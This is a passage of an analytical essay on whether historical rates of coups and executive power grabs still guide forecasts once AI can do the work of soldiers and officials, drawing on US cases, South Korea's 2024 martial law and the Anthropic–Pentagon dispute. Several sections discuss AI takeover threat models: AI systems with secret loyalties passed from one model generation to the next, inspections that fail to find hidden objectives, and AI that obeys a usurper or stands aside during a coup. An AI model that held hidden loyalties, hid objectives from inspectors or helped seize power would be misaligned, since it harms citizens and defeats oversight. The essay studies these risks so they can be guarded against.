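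If presidents risked little by failing, their failures are weak evidence about more ambitious attempts. A president could try to add justices or seize steel mills and go back to governing if it didn't work. Openly cancelling an election would risk prison, so a president would try it only with much better odds. Nobody in the United States has tried it, and the sceptic can't count six failed lesser attempts as failed attempts to cancel an election. AI could change which attempts seem worth making, either by improving the odds or by making the preparations easy to deny. Any attempts that followed would be ones that earlier presidents had considered and rejected.

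### Whether a near miss shows strength or luck

Laplace's rule counts a narrow escape the same as an easy victory. Suppose that American checks are either strong or weak, and that the forecaster initially considers the two equally likely.

| Result of an attempt | If checks are strong | If checks are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped easily | 80% | 40% |
| Stopped narrowly | 15% | 30% |
| Succeeds | 5% | 30% |

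If she hears only that the attempt was stopped, her confidence that the checks are strong rises from 50% to 58% (95 / (95 + 70)). If she also hears that the attempt nearly succeeded, her confidence falls to 33% (15 / (15 + 30)). The same event can therefore raise or lower her confidence, depending on whether she records the margin.

One way to estimate how close an overreach came to succeeding is to count the separate things that would have had to go differently. Truman's seizure of the steel mills would have stood if two Supreme Court justices had changed their votes, but it is a poor example of a seizure of power because that ruling would have made it legal. The count is less clear for the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Pence's refusal to block certification was one person's decision, but a different vice president would not have settled the matter alone, because governors, courts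 and both houses of Congress would still have had a say. The attempt's failure therefore seems to owe more to these overlapping safeguards than to luck. Luck seems to have mattered more in Watergate, since the tapes were so important and Nixon had made them himself.

It is hard to judge afterward how close an attempt came to succeeding. Participants tend to exaggerate the danger they averted, and a historian can make almost any outcome look fragile by listing the accidents that led to it. An attempt may also seem to have nearly succeeded because the defenders did only what was needed to stop it. For example, the Justice Department officials who threatened to resign in 2021 never had to go further, so we don't know what else they would have done.

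### What each check needed

The checks fall into four groups, according to whether they relied on officials willing to refuse, courts that others obeyed, legislators or voters.

| Episode | Officials | Courts | Legislators | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-packing, 1937 | Little part | Removed much of the motive | Decisive | Little direct part |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Carried out the order | Decisive | Did not act | No part |
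| Watergate, 1972–74 | Delayed and exposed it | Decisive | Decisive | Outcry after the firing |
| 2020 election | Decisive | Decisive | Certified the result, but did not convict | Had produced the result |
| Troop deployments, 2025 | Carried out the order | Decisive | Did not act | No direct part |
| Elections order, 2025 | Some states sued | Decisive | Did not act | No direct part |
| Wilmington and disfranchisement | Some took part | Declined to help | Southern legislatures led it | Lost the vote |
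| Internment, 1942 | Objected, then complied | Upheld removal | Supported it | Mostly approved |

If AI does officials' work, the most obvious loss is officials who can refuse orders. Even human refusals protect less than their fame suggests when the leader can replace whoever refuses, as Nixon did until the third official he tried complied. If each official would refuse an order with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that k officials all refuse is r^k. With r at 90%, that probability is 73% for three officials and 35% for ten. Refusal works much better when the plan requires several people in different offices to agree. If four have to cooperate and each refuses half the time, the plan succeeds only about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

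The threatened resignations of 2021 also worked because Clark would have inherited a department without its leaders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks for legality. When officials resign in protest, he replaces them with more AI. Their resignations help him because they vacate posts he wanted to automate. He would also have fewer witnesses like Dean, Butterfield and the Justice Department's leaders, who all told investigators what they had seen.

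Courts would still be able to rule, but their rulings also take effect through officials. The steel companies sued Sawyer rather than Truman. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin relied on the same precedent in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She answered the objection that a court can't issue a declaratory judgment against the president by noting that her order was directed at the agencies carrying out his instructions. A judge can threaten an agency head with a fine or jail. If AI systems under the president's control do the agency's work, there may be only one loyal appointee left to threaten, and the marshals who enforce court orders belong to the executive branch. Courts would keep their influence over people outside that branch, such as state officials and bankers who won't act on an order that a court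 has declared void.

If AI systems replaced executive branch officials, Congress could still block a president who needed a new law, as it did in 1937 with Roosevelt's court-packing plan. But it would lose influence over a president who didn't need one, because cutting off money works only if someone in the executive branch stops spending it, and impeachment depends on evidence that officials have usually supplied.

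Voters are the check furthest from the federal bureaucracy. State and local officials run American elections, and a president who automated every federal department would not replace Raffensperger or the people who count ballots in Georgia. Whether voters would use their power is less certain. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me*, an essay on AI and American democracy, cites research finding that voters don't punish anti-democratic actions at the polls, even when they oppose them. It also argues that AI makes it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. Its example is COMPAS, a program that some courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A Wisconsin defendant challenged its use and lost, although the state's supreme court acknowledged that its workings were opaque. Voters who can't tell whether the president, an agency or a supplier chose a policy will find it hard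 to punish anyone for it.

The checks that would survive best are therefore the ones that operate outside the executive branch and don't depend on its staff to carry them out. The defeat of court-packing and the part that state officials played in 2020 fit this description, but the check on the steel seizure depended entirely on Truman and Sawyer obeying the Supreme Court.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

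In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for everything the law allowed. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier AI model on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

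In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it didn't, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

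After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency in a February 27 social media post to stop using its products. Hegseth then applied the supply-chain label and ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and six other agencies issued orders to drop Claude, most of them within hours. Lin later ruled those orders unlawful. Human officials had carried them out without waiting for a judge, so the comparison with AI should not assume that people always hesitate.

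OpenAI became the replacement within hours, when it announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, Scientific American reported. It then added limits on surveillance after a backlash inside and outside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the safeguards in the original deal as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August Lin set aside the label under one law and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label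 under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

The government's argument is stronger than its announcement made it seem. Elected leaders are supposed to control the military, and a supplier with a veto over lawful operations would itself be an unaccountable power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this point for the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, while agreeing with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security". Anyone worried about AI companies seizing power has reason to take the argument seriously. But it does not explain why Hegseth needed to punish the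 company when, as Lin said, he was free to hire another one.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the opinion, reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to stop it working as the department wants, whatever their motive. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training. On that reading, a company that trained its models to refuse certain military orders could presumably receive the same label, even if it announced the refusals in advance. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for deception and sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the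 same label.

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, according to a Korean summary of the same report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with the support of 17 former national security officials. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

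The dispute tests whether a supplier's refusal can restrain the executive as an official's refusal can. It doesn't count as an attempted power grab, because nobody has shown that the department wanted AI for anything illegal. So far the results are poor. Anthropic kept its own model out of the uses it objected to, but the department could still look elsewhere, as Nixon turned to Bork after other officials refused. The most encouraging result is the delay of several months, which gave courts and the public time to react. Future delays will be shorter if the military makes its suppliers easier to replace.

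Forethought recommends terms of service that forbid governments from using AI for a coup. It also recommends that militaries buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can build hidden loyalties into all of their systems. The dispute shows that these two safeguards can conflict. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the more vendors there are, the less any one company's refusal matters unless the others refuse too. A victory for Anthropic before the full court would make it harder for the government to punish a company for refusing, but it would not oblige any other company to refuse.

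## Which features of AI scenarios break the comparison

A base rate applies to a new case only if the causes of the past outcomes still operate. Past usurpers depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse, on many people keeping the plot secret, and on having at least as much force as anyone willing to fight them. An AI-enabled seizure could remove some of these conditions and leave others in place, so a forecaster has to check each one separately.

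Forethought lists three risk factors. An AI workforce could have a singular loyalty, openly obeying one person or a small group rather than the law or an office. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy, that their rivals and overseers lack. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three would require AI far more capable than any then available. The first two also require governments and armies to rely on such systems. Its scenarios also differ from past coups in that events move faster, the usurper may run a company, and the new regime may never end.

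### Dependence on human cooperation

Past usurpers had to win over civilians as well as soldiers. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* describes civilian support as a common, if not critical, part of coups, and gives Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea as recent examples. Someone who owned an AI workforce loyal only to them would not need to win that support, because they could give orders instead.

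Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies, and worries about cases where the law and the leader conflict. In one scenario, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. AI systems could therefore become loyal to one person without anyone having planned a coup. A usurper might also hesitate to rely on AI. 80,000 Hours points out that if people suspect AI systems of pursuing their own goals, power-seekers have reason to fear the systems will turn on them.

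Singh's account of coups as contests over expectations, in which soldiers back whoever they think will win, suggests that comparability can break before machines have replaced nearly everyone. As Davidson explains on AXRP, most officers may dislike the government, yet each enforces its orders because she expects the others to do so. The same officers would enforce a usurper's orders if they expected each other to. Either arrangement is stable once everyone believes in it, so plotters try to change everyone's expectations at once. Besides seizing the radio station, they can call the senior commanders together, announce that all of them support the coup, and let each one notice that nobody objects. A minority can win this way against a majority that would have beaten it in a fight, because the members of the majority don't learn how many others oppose the coup.

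The political scientist Erica De Bruin gives three examples of how small the minority can be, which 80,000 Hours repeats: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and ten in Ghana. Gabon is the weakest of the three because the coup was soon reversed. 80,000 Hours dates it to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. A group of young lieutenants overthrew President Léon M'ba and held power for just under two days, according to First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*. French troops then flew in and restored him. *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), a news digest from that month, reports that the troops took five hours to subdue the rebels' camp and that at least 18 Gabonese soldiers died. The coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, and Marshall, in *Conflict Trends in Africa*, gives it the same code as the failed Ethiopian coup of 1960.

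The other two coups succeeded. The sixty soldiers who deposed Soglo in Dahomey in December 1967 were about 4% of the country's forces, based on the 1,500 men Time reported in 1969. But Soglo was a general whom the army had put in power, the trade unions were on strike against his budget cuts, and the country went through five coups in six years. The coup in Ghana on December 31, 1981 brought back Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer who had already ruled for several months in 1979, so other soldiers knew whom they would be joining. Small forces were enough where few people would defend the government, so these cases are of little use for estimating the risk of a power seizure in Washington.

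In December 2025, soldiers in Benin (formerly Dahomey) again announced on television that they had taken over, but they failed. AFP reports that perhaps the most important reason was that they had not captured President Patrice Talon, who was able to call on Nigeria for help. Nigeria sent jets and troops. The rescuers in both Gabon and Benin came from abroad, so they did not have to guess which side the local officers would choose, but no foreign army could rescue the United States government in this way.

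Davidson argues that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a usurper and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to seize power. Inaction is therefore a dangerous default, although a cautious designer might well choose it. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies to examine why rulers who keep rival forces alongside the army are harder to overthrow. She found that the rival forces worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for the plotters to coordinate. AI systems that did nothing during a coup would remove that resistance even if no usurper controlled them.

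As of late 2026, a leader seizing power would still depend on people to guard, arrest and fight. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the website Metaculus who see a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, and one such system would be far less than an automated garrison. Leaders already depend less on people for office work, where they can replace some reluctant officials with software.

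### South Korea, December 3–4, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted an incumbent takeover in a single night, and the people he relied on have since testified about what they did. The country was rich and had been a democracy for 37 years. The attempt doesn't belong on Powell and Thyne's coup list, because a sitting president made it, or in datasets of democratic breakdowns, because it failed.

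Yoon's opponents controlled the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand that he do so. To end Yoon's martial law, 151 legislators had to reach the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. Minutes earlier he had told a hastily gathered group of ministers, and several had objected. Their objections had no effect because he didn't need the ministers to do anything, so an automated force would have made no difference at this stage.

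Between about 10:50 and 11:40 p.m., police closed the Assembly's gates, reopened them, and closed them again. They let legislators and staff through for roughly half an hour, starting soon after 11, because they doubted they had the legal authority to keep them out. They closed the gates again after the army issued a decree banning political activity. The Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, and many others climbed over the fence. A cordon of machines ordered to admit nobody would have kept the gates shut throughout and could have watched the whole fence.

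Meanwhile, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who oversaw the restricted airspace above the capital, held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. They landed beside the Assembly at about 11:48, some forty minutes later than they might have. If software had cleared every flight a senior commander requested, the soldiers would have arrived while most legislators were still outside.

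At about 12:30 a.m., soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where staff had piled up furniture and sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned, said there didn't seem to be a quorum yet, and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak judged the order illegal and did not carry it out. Yoon denies ordering the removal of legislators. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order and told the troops coming behind him to wait at a bridge instead of crossing the river. Obedient machines would have mattered most at this point, because the soldiers were already inside and could probably have cleared the chamber.

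At 1:01 a.m. on December 4, 2024, all 190 South Korean legislators present voted to end President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law, and the soldiers began to leave. Yoon did not announce that he would comply until 4:27. Before then, according to prosecutors, he told a general that he could declare martial law again, but his troops had already stopped cooperating. If he had commanded machines that took orders only from him, he could have ignored the vote.

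That night, Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, heard a list of politicians the military wanted to arrest and did not help find them. A team on its way to seize the election commission's computer servers held back after military lawyers objected. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it noted that the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

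Yoon sent several hundred soldiers to the Assembly, out of about half a million in the armed forces. Replacing one elite unit and one airspace controller with obedient machines, perhaps 0.1% of the military, might have been enough to prevent the vote. But it would not have made Yoon a dictator, because he would still have faced large crowds, a hostile opposition and an army whose other commanders had not promised to support him. He had also done little to convince anyone that he had already won, and television viewers could see legislators climbing the Assembly fence.

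The soldiers in Seoul protected democracy by doing very little, because Yoon needed them to act, but the same inaction would help the usurper in Davidson's example, who needs the 90% only to stand aside. A rule requiring military AI to do nothing in a crisis would therefore have stopped Yoon but could help someone else. A rule requiring it to follow the law would be better, but hard to apply in the time available. Declaring martial law is a lawful power of the president, and Kwak had to decide within minutes whether Yoon had abused it, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months.

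### Whether anyone can detect the plot

Many plots fail before they start because somebody talks. The 281 conspiracies on the Cline Center's list never got as far as an attempt. Suppose each conspirator has a chance q of giving the plot away, independently of the others. With n conspirators, it stays secret with probability

(1 − q)^n

If each conspirator has an independent 3% chance of exposing the plot, sixty conspirators keep the secret 16% of the time, and three keep it 91% of the time. Plotters therefore usually face a trade-off, because recruiting more people makes the coup itself easier, but every officer they approach might report them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, opens with the observation that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move any troops and can "simply announce that they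 have taken power".

AI systems with secret loyalties would let someone prepare extensively to seize power while hardly any human being knew. In Forethought's account, a chief executive whose company had automated its own research could have each generation of AI systems make the next secretly loyal, until some of them were working in the government and the army. AI would also let someone build a private armed force with few people knowing. This used to take many workers and a long time, both of which are hard to hide.

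The secrecy would have to be almost perfect, though. AI systems derived from the same compromised source share the same flaw, so finding it in one could expose them all, whereas human conspirators can deny knowing one another. Inspectors can also examine an AI system's internals and training data, which they can't do with a human conspirator. If each of five independent inspections had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, all five would miss it 17% of the time (0.7^5). A plot with three human members would then stay secret about 15% of the time, roughly as often as the one with sixty.

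That calculation depends heavily on the inspectors being independent. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both worry that inspectors may not get enough access, or may have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. All five could then miss the same thing. Researchers have shown that they can train models to hide an objective, but 80,000 Hours describes the results so far as very basic and easy to detect. Nobody has found a secret political loyalty in a deployed system, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders have not looked thoroughly.

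### Unequal capabilities and the release of Mythos

Past coups were mostly contests between people with similar equipment. A colonel with tanks could be opposed by other colonels with tanks, and a president who packed a court faced opponents with their own lawyers. States have sometimes held large technical advantages, as the United States did when it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. But thousands of people had to build, guard and deliver the bombs, so no individual could use that monopoly to take over the country.

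Forethought expects AI to differ from past cases in two ways. Fewer companies may develop frontier AI, because costs are rising, because governments may merge projects for security, or because the first company to automate AI research gains a lead over the rest. Fewer people inside the leading company may also have access to its AI, as executives restrict dangerous capabilities and replace the researchers who used to work with them. One person might eventually direct millions of AI systems that nobody else could match.

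How far ahead such a person would be depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of k months is worth a factor of

2^(k/d)

If AI capability doubles every six months, a company with a six-month lead has twice the capability of its rivals. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would give it 64 times their capability. Companies already use new models internally for some months before releasing them, so a delay that is harmless today could become dangerous even if it stays the same length.

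In April 2026 Anthropic tested these ideas in practice, perhaps unintentionally. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, including some that people had overlooked for decades. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and limited access to its staff, a small group of customers, and the partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

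People who write about AI-enabled coups disagreed about whether Glasswing was exclusive access or a defence against it. The favourable reading is that Anthropic gave defenders a head start before other companies caught up and similar tools reached attackers. Forethought had recommended much the same thing a year earlier, which was to use powerful hacking capabilities to secure critical systems before deploying those capabilities widely. Glasswing also gave many organisations access to the model, including at least one competitor of Anthropic, Google.

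The unfavourable reading is that a private company decided by itself which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust, with no public rules or accountability to voters, and everyone else had to rely on its judgement. Good intentions don't answer this criticism, since Forethought had predicted that companies would restrict access precisely because they had sound safety reasons to do so. Some critics added that a country is no longer fully sovereign if it needs an American company's permission to secure its own networks.

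The favourable reading better describes what happened between organisations. Access is exclusive when rivals and overseers lack the capability, and here a rival had the model and a government had tested it. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, so no company has the kind of lead that most worries Forethought. The unfavourable reading is right about who made the decision. Neither side could say much about access inside Anthropic, such as who can use the strongest model without restrictions and who reviews what they do with it. A seizure by a small group would depend on these details, and outsiders know little about them at any of the leading companies.

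### Speed compared with courts and elections

Courts and elections have always been too slow to stop coups, so a faster coup would not make them any less effective. Other soldiers stop coups within hours or days, if anyone does. Incumbent takeovers have usually been slow, which has given judges and voters time to respond. The Supreme Court needed about eight weeks to rule against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and Hungarians had several chances to vote Orbán out before they did so.

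Forethought suggests that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and 80,000 Hours adds that elections might come too rarely to have much influence if progress were very fast. But a takeover is only partly a matter of thinking. Judges' seats have to fall vacant, legislatures have to meet, and factories take time to build. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this situation. If a task takes time T, a share s of it can't be hurried, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the new time is

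T × (s + (1 − s) / k)

Venezuela's takeover took about eight years, from Chávez's election in 1998 to 2006, when Corrales considers the country a semi-autocracy. If AI had made three quarters of that process ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the takeover would still have taken 2.6 years, and an American president on that schedule would face at least one national election. If AI had sped up nine tenths of the process by the same factor, it would have taken about a year and a half, which fits between two national elections. The steps that AI can't speed up therefore matter more than how fast it makes the others, and laws that require waiting periods or the agreement of several bodies would protect more than they used to.

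Courts and legislatures can also move quickly when they have to. South Korea's Assembly voted two and a half hours after Yoon's declaration of martial law, and American judges have issued emergency orders the same day someone requested them. A fast decline in democracy also doesn't require AI. Nobody has shown that AI was an important cause of the sharp fall in V-Dem's democracy scores for the United States in 2025.

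### Company executives as usurpers

Coup leaders in the datasets already commanded soldiers or held office. Powell and Thyne leave out companies, so their data give a forecaster no frequency of seizures by companies to adjust for AI.

Older history offers a partial precedent. In 1757 the English East India Company used its own army to overthrow the ruler of Bengal at the battle of Plassey. Most of its roughly 3,000 soldiers were Indian, and it won largely because one of its opponent's generals, Mir Jafar, had agreed to keep his much larger force out of the fighting. Like the plotters in Singh's account, the company therefore needed some people to fight for it and others to stand aside. It also attacked a foreign state, with the British government's approval.

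AI could change how much wealth a company can have and what it can do with that wealth. Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equivalent to 0.6% of what the world produces. 80,000 Hours estimates that employers worldwide spend about $50 trillion a year on human labour. If AI did a tenth of that work and one company collected the money, its revenue would be $5 trillion, more than seven times Walmart's. Money alone doesn't overthrow governments, but the executive in Forethought's scenario could also convert general-purpose factories and robots to military use without persuading any officers, or take control of the army's own machines through secret loyalties.

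Either route would require far more automation than any company has, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that the government still had more leverage than AI companies in 2026. But the government's chosen supplier will train each new version of its AI, and Forethought worries that training could give someone a way to seize power.

### Whether the usurper ever loses power

Every usurper in the historical record has died, lost power or grown old. In Dahomey, younger officers removed Soglo after two years, and First describes the pattern that followed as "military cannibalism", with one commander ousting another. Rulers who avoid coups still depend on a working society. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so many groups were dissatisfied with how it ran the country.

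Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a ruler replace the workers who might strike and then the allies who might plot, and that AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death. This would require very thorough automation, with systems that kept the same goals for decades while other systems repaired and replaced them. Foreign powers would also have to be too weak or too unwilling to interfere. Nothing that exists in 2026 comes close, so there is no direct evidence about whether this could happen.

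Permanence has little to do with how likely any one attempt is to succeed, but a great deal to do with how much harm a success does. Suppose democracies fall to usurpers with a yearly probability h, and usurpers' regimes end, with democracy returning, with a yearly probability e. In the long run, the share of time a country spends under a usurper is

h / (h + e)

Davidson guesses that the United States without AI would have a 0.07% chance of a power seizure each year. At that rate, if the resulting regimes last 20 years on average, they have a 5% chance of ending each year, and the country spends 1.4% of its time under one in the long run. If they last 1,000 years on average, their annual chance of ending falls to 0.1% and the share rises to 41%, even though a seizure is no more likely in any given year of democracy. If they never end, the country eventually comes under one permanently.

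The prospect of holding power permanently could also tempt more people to try to seize it. If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure, a 10% chance of success is enough to break even. The historical frequency of attempts reflects power that people could usually expect to lose again.

### How much of the comparison survives

These features also affect one another. Openly loyal AI inside a company would make secret loyalties easier to create, and exclusive access would make them harder for anyone else to find. The nuclear example suggests that unequal capabilities threaten a state from within mainly when their owner no longer needs many people to use them. Most of the other changes therefore depend on the first. A forecaster who expects AI to leave soldiers and officials in place for the next ten years can still use most of the historical record to estimate the risk over that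 period.

In the ratings below, "breaks" means that past frequencies provide almost no evidence about that part of the problem. Any claim that the risk is higher needs a separate argument.

| Feature | Comparability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human cooperation | Breaks, once obedient machines can do the critical jobs | Refusal by soldiers and officials shaped most past outcomes. A small automated share in the right place could be enough, but in 2026 people still do this work. |
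| Detectability | Weakens | Fewer people could betray the plot, but inspectors can examine AI systems in ways they can't examine officers. |
| Unequal capabilities | Weakens | Earlier monopolies needed thousands of people to operate them. Several companies are now near the frontier, though access within each is hard to check. |
| Speed | Preserves for coups, weakens for takeovers | Coups never waited for courts or elections. Takeovers did, and some of their steps can't be hurried. |
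| Company executives | Breaks | Coup datasets exclude them, and past companies needed human soldiers or the help of a state. |
| Permanence | Weakens for the chance of a seizure, breaks for the harm | A lasting prize may attract more attempts, and the lifespans of past regimes would no longer be a guide to how long a new one lasts. |

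## Whether lack of precedent means the risk is understated

In its barest form, the argument from lack of precedent has four steps:

1. Every recorded coup and takeover happened while rulers and would-be rulers needed many people to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI may end that need.
3. So past frequencies may not describe a world with advanced AI.
4. So past frequencies understate the risk.

Hardly anyone disputes that past rulers needed other people's cooperation. The claim that AI will end that need is a forecast. If it does, the frequency of past power seizures will no longer be a guide to the risk, but it could overstate the risk as well as understate it.

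Depending on people weakened governments as well as usurpers. Sixty soldiers could take over Dahomey in 1967 because the rest of the army stood aside. Machines that defended the constitution without waiting to see who would win might have stopped the coup. A forecaster who knew only that machines had replaced soldiers couldn't say whether coups would become more common or less.

Lack of precedent undermines confidence in a high estimate as much as in a low one, so the same reasoning applies to countries where coups are frequent. At the average rate since 1950, a country has a more than even chance of a successful coup within 30 years. If AI makes that record irrelevant, the four steps don't imply that the true figure is higher still.

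Lack of precedent also doesn't provide an estimate of the risk. Assigning a 50% chance because a seizure either happens or doesn't gives an answer that depends on the period chosen, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one period to another. A 50% risk over 30 years is about 2.3% a year, while a 50% risk each year makes a seizure within 30 years practically certain.

Part of the conclusion still holds, because a forecaster who seriously doubts an estimate close to zero should usually raise it. How far she should raise it depends on what she thinks would happen without the old protections, which requires a separate argument.

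### Russell's chicken

In *On Induction*, a chapter published in 1912, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asks what reason anyone has to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. One of his examples is a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule of succession, a chicken that has eaten on 100 mornings in a row should put the chance of missing its next meal at 1 in 102. That estimate falls with each meal, so it is lowest on the morning the man kills the chicken.

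The mistake is extrapolation, which means estimating what happens under conditions the data don't cover. Suppose the man kills his chickens when they reach two kilograms. Every morning in the record comes from a lighter chicken, so the record can't show what happens at two kilograms, however many mornings it includes.

The political data have a similar gap. Every coup and takeover on record depended on a fair number of people, since even small bands of plotters needed other soldiers to stand aside. The question about AI is how high the yearly risk would be if a usurper needed almost no one, and there are no recorded cases of that. A curve in which the risk climbs steeply as the number of people needed approaches zero may fit the recorded cases as well as one in which it stays flat.

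The chicken story is persuasive partly because the listener knows how it ends. A chicken that expected to die every morning, because each day was new, would have been wrong every time but one. To predict better, it needed information about the farmer.

Russell gives the example of a man who has seen a great many white swans and soundly concludes that all swans are probably white. If the man then learns that colour varies a lot within many species, he should become less confident, but this doesn't show an error in his earlier reasoning, because Russell holds that a probability is always relative to the data behind it. Similarly, evidence that AI could replace soldiers would be a reason to revise Treisman's hazards for the future, but it wouldn't show that he had calculated them wrongly.

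Russell also describes a better kind of rule. Balloons are an exception to "unsupported bodies in air fall", but the law of gravitation has no known exceptions and helps explain both why stones drop and why balloons rise. "Rich, old democracies survive" resembles the rule about falling bodies. If it included the reason they survive, a forecaster would know what to expect once that reason no longer held.

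### The premise that Davidson and Hadshar add

Davidson also argues that usurpers' need for other people did much to restrain them. On AXRP, he says that historically, a leader who wanted to escape constitutional limits had to hold a broad coalition together. He therefore needed an ideology or a justification that his supporters could accept, which ruled out the most brazen moves. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, but AI systems could follow illegal orders far more readily. Davidson adds that current law might allow the military to program its robots simply to obey the president.

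Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, applies the argument more widely on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. Ordinary citizens have leverage for the same reason. A government that cancelled an election today would seriously harm itself, because people could strike or rebel. If machines did the work and the fighting, people might still be upset, but Hadshar doubts their anger would matter.

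According to the show notes for Davidson's own 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, industrial countries needed educated citizens, which helped democracy flourish, and artificial general intelligence would reverse that. This historical argument is close to von Knebel's.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their rulers depend less on citizens' work and taxes. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. Hadshar leaves open whether its institutions were already strong enough to protect democracy before the oil arrived, or whether 30% is too little to undermine it.

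These examples are weak evidence about democracies, since neither the Gulf monarchies nor Equatorial Guinea was democratic when the oil money came. They suggest at most that such income helps an autocracy last. Venezuela is a closer match because it was an oil-rich democracy that an elected president turned into an autocracy, but its democracy had already survived forty years of oil wealth. All of these rulers also still needed human soldiers.

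The premise that people's refusal to cooperate was the main protection against power seizures has better support for sudden uses of force than for gradual takeovers. Reluctant soldiers helped defeat martial law in Seoul in 2024, whereas Chávez carried out most of his takeover with willing helpers. The historical rate is too low if refusal was the main protection, AI removes it, and nothing else replaces it, but critics have reason to question each of these conditions.

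### Earlier technologies

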